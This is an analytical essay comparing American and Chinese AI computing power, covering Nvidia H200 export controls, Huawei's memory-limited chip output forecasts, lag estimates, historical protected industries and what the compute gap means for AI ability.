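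Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, often argued that American export controls were handing a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that controls on chipmaking tools have left Huawei short of chips to sell, and that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips whatever exports Washington allowed.

The H200 case mostly supports the think tank. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing let in few of the chips. In early November, about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Huang's argument may be stronger for earlier years, since Beijing's push for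 domestic chips grew as American restrictions tightened.

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. But the figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If all of them had come from the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October, each would have cost only $4,000, far below the market price. Either Nvidia sold many of them at other times or to other buyers, or the stockpile is smaller. China now matters little to Nvidia's business, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter.

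Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Companies applied to send China somewhat more than 3 million Nvidia and AMD chips.

Prices suggest that many Chinese customers would still choose Nvidia. In October a university agreed to pay 437,350 yuan each for two H200s (more than $60,000 at about seven yuan to the dollar), according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the much faster B300 costs roughly $40,000. The price quoted in mainland China for a server with eight H200s had about tripled in a year. The university's order was tiny and the server price was only an asking price, so both are weak evidence of what large companies pay.

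The largest developers have also shown a preference for foreign chips. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reached the same view of the wider market in July. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies also rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. That is slightly more than all the computing power Chinese chipmakers had ever supplied, although both numbers are uncertain enough that the order could be reversed.

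## Forecasting how far American and Chinese computing power will diverge

Much of the apparent conflict between forecasts of Chinese computing power arises because they count different things, but some of the disagreement is real. In one forecast, Huawei makes about 1% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2028. In another, Chinese factories make more AI chips that year than Chinese customers want. In a third, China has about 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2031.

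### From wafers to computing power

Epoch AI has published the most detailed forecast. It expects Huawei to run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before anything else, so its calculation starts with memory:

computing power = memory wafers × usable memory per wafer ÷ memory per chip × speed per chip

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's main memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. It expects 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so chips finished in 2028 come from wafers that CXMT starts between August 2027 and July 2028. If its output rises steadily, CXMT will start an average of about 60,000 wafers a month over that period. For 2026, such timing adjustments cut Huawei's estimated output to a quarter of what it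 would otherwise be.

Epoch AI then assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. A smaller supplier, XMC, adds an amount equal to a tenth of CXMT's output. Together they supply about 23 million gigabytes in 2026 after defects, enough for 240,000 of Huawei's 950DTs at 96 gigabytes each. Multiplying by the chip's speed gives about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does a similar calculation for Nvidia, assuming it takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028.

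| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, counting only Ascends with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. Chinese memory production grows quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that the overall gap only halves. Huawei makes just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

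The 1% figure probably underestimates Huawei's total future output. In 2026 that output is about 1/26 of Nvidia's, far above the 1/200 in the table, because most of Huawei's chips use stockpiled Korean HBM or slower Chinese memory. The stockpile is running out, but Huawei can still get the slower memory. Epoch AI saw no sign that Huawei planned to keep using the slower memory, but Huawei has since added the 960PR to its plans, and that chip's low bandwidth suggests that it may use slower memory too. The 960PR should be about as fast as an H100, so making a million of them in 2028 would double Huawei's output.

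Huawei also now plans to launch the 970 in 2028, while the forecast assumes that the 960 will be its main chip that year. The 970 is 1.8 times as fast as the 960 at 8 bits. If it carries the same amount of memory and Huawei could switch all its HBM to it at once, HBM chips would supply 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Adding a million 960PRs brings the total to 2.8 million, or about 3% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also assumes that Chinese factories can make enough logic dies and packages to match the memory, so the true figure could be lower.

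Smuggling would have to be enormous to narrow the gap much. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausibly large.

In its optimistic case for 2030, Chinese firms process 2 million memory wafers a month, compared with an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12 to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028. This comparison favors Huawei because it uses Nvidia's output from two years earlier. If Nvidia's output grew by another 50% a year, it would reach 225 million in 2030, and Huawei's would be 5 to 8% of that.

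### Why the forecasts differ

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) based its forecast on chip numbers instead of memory. In its high case, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but its total computing power still falls from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's. With half as many chips, it is about 1% of Nvidia's in 2027. CFR's forecast agrees with Epoch AI's, which is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because both multiply assumed volumes by the speeds in the two companies' roadmaps.

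The brokerage Bernstein projects that China's domestic supply of AI chips will pass domestic demand by 2028. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a similar forecast for sales inside China. Neither forecast is much help in estimating the gap with the United States. Brazilian firms, for example, had almost the whole legal market for small computers and were still typically three to five years behind on price.

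Demand also depends on how much Chinese companies can spend. CFR cites a Goldman Sachs projection that American cloud companies' investment will rise from seven times that of their Chinese competitors to nine times by 2027. If Chinese factories supplied every chip in a market one-ninth the size of the American one, China would have no chip shortage but would still face a ninefold gap with the United States.

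CFR, however, expects China's shortage to get worse, because demand for computing grows exponentially while Chinese production does not. Bernstein's own figures also suggest substantial demand. It expects Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba to spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026, according to *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter. At the production levels Epoch AI estimates, China would have a surplus in 2028 only if demand stalled or customers met most of their needs abroad.

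The 15% figure is China's projected share of the electrical power of the world's AI data centres in 2031. It comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and appears in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. China now has about 11.5% of the power but only about 5% of the computing power, because its chips do less work per watt. If that difference in efficiency stays the same, 15% of the power in 2031 would give China about 7% of the computing power. The United States would have a little under 70% of the power, and therefore about 11 times as much computing power as China.

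*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent. It forecasts that the United States will have between 3 and 17 times as much in 2030, depending on American policy and Chinese production.

| Forecast | What it compares | Result |
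|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Yearly output of Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, against Nvidia's | About 1% in 2028 |
| CFR, high case | Yearly output of all Huawei AI chips, against Nvidia's | 2% in 2027 |
| Bernstein | Chinese supply, against Chinese demand | Supply passes demand by 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | China's share of the power capacity of all AI data centres | About 15% by 2031 |
| Rhodium Group | American installed computing, against all that Chinese firms can use | 3 to 17 times in 2030 |

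A country's share of total computing power can stay well above its share of new production for years, because the total includes older chips, imports and rented capacity. But the 15% forecast still requires a large supply of new chips. Most of the world's AI computing power in 2031 will come from chips made after 2026, so a 7% share requires something like Epoch AI's optimistic memory case or large continuing imports.

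China's government may be planning for less computing power than the optimistic case assumes. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a ministry target for the country's total AI computing capacity. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, so at 16-bit precision the target equals about 10 million H100s. Officials put capacity at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, so reaching the target would take growth of about 44% a year. The source is a minor news site and the target's unit is unclear, but a total equal to 10 million H100s would be less than Huawei makes in a single year in the optimistic case.

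### What the gap means in years

The lag formula turns these ratios into time. At 3.3-fold yearly growth, the recent pace for the world's total AI computing capacity, a 26-fold gap is:

ln(26) / ln(3.3) ≈ 2.7 years

On that assumption, Huawei makes as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia did in late 2023. Nvidia's output may have grown at a different rate from the world total. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's lag would be 3.6 years.

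The next table shows how the ratio gap changes when the frontier slows or the lag gets shorter.

| Yearly growth of the frontier | Lag of 1.5 years | Lag of 2.7 years | Lag of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 6 | 26 | 119 |
| 2.2-fold | 3.3 | 8.6 | 23 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 1.25-fold | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Cutting the lag from 2.7 years to 1.5 would reduce the gap from 26-fold to 6-fold. If growth at the frontier slowed from 3.3-fold to 2.2-fold a year, the gap would shrink nearly as much even if Huawei stayed 2.7 years behind. But the gap would not fully reflect that slowdown until it had lasted 2.7 years.

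Europe 2031 estimates that the growth of the world's AI computing capacity has already slowed from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold a year and will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML cannot supply lithography machines fast enough. Capacity would still rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts in 2031.

On these figures, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power shrinks while China's lag in years grows. If the United States has about 70% of the world's computing power now and China 5%, the ratio is 14 to 1, a lag of about 2.2 years at 3.3-fold annual growth. By 2031 the ratio falls to about 11 to 1. But the world's capacity will have grown about twelvefold by then, so China would have roughly what the United States had in early 2026, a lag of five years.

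Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 also implies a longer lag than today's. The 1 million H100-equivalents it expects from Huawei would match Nvidia's output from about 4.6 years earlier. If Huawei makes 3 million, the lag would be 3.7 years. A follower whose output barely grows falls almost a year further behind each year.

China's total stock of chips has grown faster than that. Chinese companies owned 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million two years later, according to Epoch AI figures in *Weekly*, which leave out smuggled and rented chips. Their stock grew about 2.2-fold a year, but the world total grew 3.3-fold a year, so the Chinese share must have fallen by more than half. If the frontier has now slowed to 2.2-fold, China would hold its share by continuing to grow at the same rate.

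### How earlier forecasts turned out

The CIA predicted in 1985 that the Soviet Union would fall further behind in computing during the rest of the decade. It expected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985 and no production of 256-kilobit memory chips until the late 1980s. The El'brus-2, which it thought most likely to become the first Soviet supercomputer, reached full production in 1987. East Germany's Erfurt chip plant also lost ground to Intel. The CIA gave even odds of a major Soviet breakthrough in areas such as optical computing, but no such breakthrough rescued the industry.

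The assessment forecast the direction correctly, which was fairly easy because the domestic causes of the lag were not going to disappear quickly. Nothing in it suggested that the industry would lose its guaranteed customers within eight years.

Analysts have recently tended to underestimate how much Huawei could make. Huawei stunned them in August 2023 by releasing a phone with a 7 nm Chinese processor, according to *Chapter 4*, an online account of high-technology competition. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Huawei made about 800,000. CFR had treated 800,000, twice the highest public estimate, as an aggressive assumption.

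Many of those chips contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. The Commerce Department may therefore have been more accurate about what Chinese factories could make than about what Huawei could sell. The stockpiles of foreign parts that explain the difference will be gone by 2028, but forecasters missed them once and could miss a similar source again.

Doubts about Chinese 7 nm manufacturing have proved partly right. A contributor to an online discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, accepted that China could make 7 nm chips but thought its defect rates were too high for the largest AI dies. Huawei has moved to much smaller dies. The contributor concluded that a chip shortage would keep China out of the race for advanced AI, but Huawei planned 750,000 of its small-die 950PRs for 2026.

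Other forecasters overestimated how quickly Chinese chips would catch up with Western ones, which were also improving. Blablová and Rahman found in July 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was three times as fast as Huawei's, down from about ten times in 2018. They thought China could match Western memory bandwidth as soon as the next generation if its recent progress continued, though they warned that controls on HBM might prevent it. Huawei's next chip with HBM, the 950DT, has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. Blablová and Rahman's main conclusion, that China would stay at least one generation behind, has held up well.

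Predictions about governments have been less accurate. In December 2025, CFR wrote that Beijing was almost certainly refusing weaker Nvidia chips as a negotiating tactic to get better ones. Washington then approved the much better H200, but Beijing kept most of them out. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) described Huawei and other local firms taking the lead instead. CFR had also warned that American policy could let 3 million H200s reach China in 2026, but Chinese policy kept that from happening.

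### China scored against the historical cases

| Condition | China's position in AI chips | Does it favour China? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to foreign components and know-how | No EUV machines and no legal supply of HBM; older lithography machines, many packaging tools and published research still available | Partly |
| Sales close to frontier firms' | Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia | Partly |
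| Rival domestic makers | Many chip designers, but few advanced factories | Yes for design, little for manufacturing |
| Credible end date or export test | No date for ending import limits or purchasing rules, and few exports | No |
| Slow-moving frontier | Computing capacity more than tripling each year until recently | No, though this may change |

China scores better than the Soviet bloc or East Germany and worse than Japan. It has a large advantage in scale. With a 20% learning rate and no spillovers, a firm with a quarter of the leader's output has unit costs about 56% higher, a gap that a government can afford to subsidise. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China's protected home market and vast production capacity reinforce each other, and that no single Western country can match the combination.

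Of eight protected industries (those of the Soviet bloc, Brazil, Japan, India, East Germany, Russia, France and Britain), only Japan's caught up. None of the three with little legal access to foreign technology did. A common rule for small samples is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives a 20% chance of catching up whether we count all eight cases, (1 + 1) / (8 + 2), or only those three, (0 + 1) / (3 + 2).

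The 20% estimate is crude, because the cases are not a random sample and two of them belonged to the same bloc. It also covers catching up at any time. Even with American partners, Japan took almost twenty years after its 1960 patent deal with IBM to match the company's mainframe hardware. At a similar pace from the October 2022 controls, China would catch up around 2042. Judging by these cases, its chance of catching up by 2030 is therefore well below 20%.

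The cases are more useful for forecasting the lag. The lag behind IBM was about the same for both generations of Soviet mainframes, and Brazil's lag stayed within a fairly narrow range. Followers seldom stagnated or gained much ground. This supports Epoch AI's expectation that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

China has several advantages that the Soviet computer industry lacked. Soviet planners set quotas that discouraged new products, while Chinese chip designers compete for customers who can compare their chips with Nvidia's. CXMT learns from selling ordinary memory in huge volumes, which no Soviet chipmaker could do. Chinese AI companies also rent foreign computing power, so their software engineers can work with frontier hardware while the chipmakers catch up. But no earlier industry had to recreate anything as difficult as an EUV machine, and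 AI chips are improving much faster than computers did in the 1970s.

### What could change the forecast

American policy affects how much foreign computing power China can get, and Chinese production affects how much that matters. Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 show both effects. Each estimate is the ratio of American computing power to the computing power Chinese firms can use.

| | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
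|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls on rented chips, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls would more than triple the gap if Chinese production disappoints, but would make much less difference if it does well. They would already double the gap in 2027, from 6-fold to 12-fold. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

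Policy affects production, although the table treats them as separate. Tighter limits on Dutch and Japanese tools would slow Chinese production directly, while limits on finished chips could speed it up by sending more customers to Huawei.

Rented chips account for the most computing power at stake in the near term. In October 2026 ServerNews reported a forecast that Chinese firms' remote access to foreign chips would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The American rule of November 2026 targets these rentals and could deprive Chinese firms of more computing power than Huawei makes in a year. One loophole, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

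Smuggling may also be larger than most estimates. Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, twice the chip's 700 watts, that is equivalent to about a million H100s, or more if many of the chips are newer and more efficient. Since the November rule, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Strict enforcement would therefore remove more computing power from China than official import figures would indicate.

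Chinese memory production matters most before 2029. Doubling it would roughly double the output of Huawei's HBM chips. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic than Epoch AI about the quality of Chinese memory. It says that Chinese HBM is one generation behind and that CXMT is already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, which SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. If so, Huawei's chips will have higher bandwidth than Epoch AI expects. But better memory does not by itself increase the number of wafers, which limits the number of chips.

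Domestic EUV machines would probably come too late to affect the rest of the decade, since even a machine working in 2030 would need further years to reach high yields. They would help with the weakness of each Chinese chip, which Epoch AI expects to become the main problem after 2028, when Chinese memory is more plentiful. Losing Dutch equipment is a more immediate danger for China because SMIC's current production depends on it.

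A blockade or war over Taiwan would reverse the American advantage in chip production, because Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and China's SMIC makes Huawei's. The forecasts of Nvidia's output assume that TSMC keeps working. If Nvidia's production stopped completely in 2028 while Huawei made 3 million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei would need almost eight years to match what Nvidia made in 2026 alone. A crisis of a year or two would leave the American lead in installed computing largely intact, unless it also destroyed data centres. Chinese firms would probably also lose access to foreign chips and to servicing for their foreign tools.

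Slower progress at the frontier would help China most reliably, because it requires no Chinese breakthrough. Europe 2031 forecasts that the main cause of such a slowdown would be a shortage of ASML's machines. But this shortage would only slow the growth of American computing power, not stop it, and the United States would still have an advantage for years because of the chips already in use.

### Computing power and AI ability

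The United States appears to lead China by less in AI models than in computing power. Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that the United States had roughly seven times China's computing capacity and a lead of six to nine months in AI models. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. In August, Rhodium Group judged China and the G7 countries level in AI models but rated the G7 and its partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing.

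Part of the explanation is that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown quickly, about 4.2-fold a year since 2018 according to CFR. At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals about 1.4 years of growth, even if the larger country spends all its extra computing power on training. A lead of six to nine months corresponds to only a two- to threefold gap in the computing power used to train the best models.

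Followers also spend less on discovering what works. Chinese developers can use published research and open models, and they can train on the answers of stronger models, a technique called distillation that American companies are trying to stop. They also have reason to economise, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek's V3 model combined several new methods that cut the cost of training and running it. But efficiency doesn't permanently replace computing power, because American companies can adopt published methods and apply them to more chips.

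National totals also don't show how much computing power one developer can use. American computing power is spread among several competing laboratories and more than a billion users of their products. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought considers the objection that China could pool its computing power while the United States could not. If the United States had nine times as much and divided it equally among five developers, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. China has not pooled its computing power so far, though Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one site. Those chips would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents and make up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

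The gap shows up more fully in how widely a country can use AI. If both countries had equally good models that needed the same computing to run, the one with seven times the computing could run seven times as many copies. But Huawei's disadvantage is smaller in running models than in training them. Measured by memory bandwidth, its output with Chinese HBM would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%.

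Research is becoming one of those uses. Parrack argues that as AI improves, more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so a computing lead increasingly speeds up progress. CNAS (2025) expected a similar cycle and predicted that the gap in AI ability would widen as export controls took hold. The present lead of six to nine months does not clearly confirm or refute this, because analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese models in different ways.

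No one knows how much extra computing speeds up research. If research speed rose in proportion to computing power, a ninefold advantage would make American research nine times as fast as China's. If it rose with the square root, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, American research would be three times as fast. Rhodium Group describes a related dispute over whether AI that builds its own successors without human help would give the leader a decisive advantage or add to progress gradually. If the advantage were decisive, a country whose models were a few months behind could suddenly fall much further behind.
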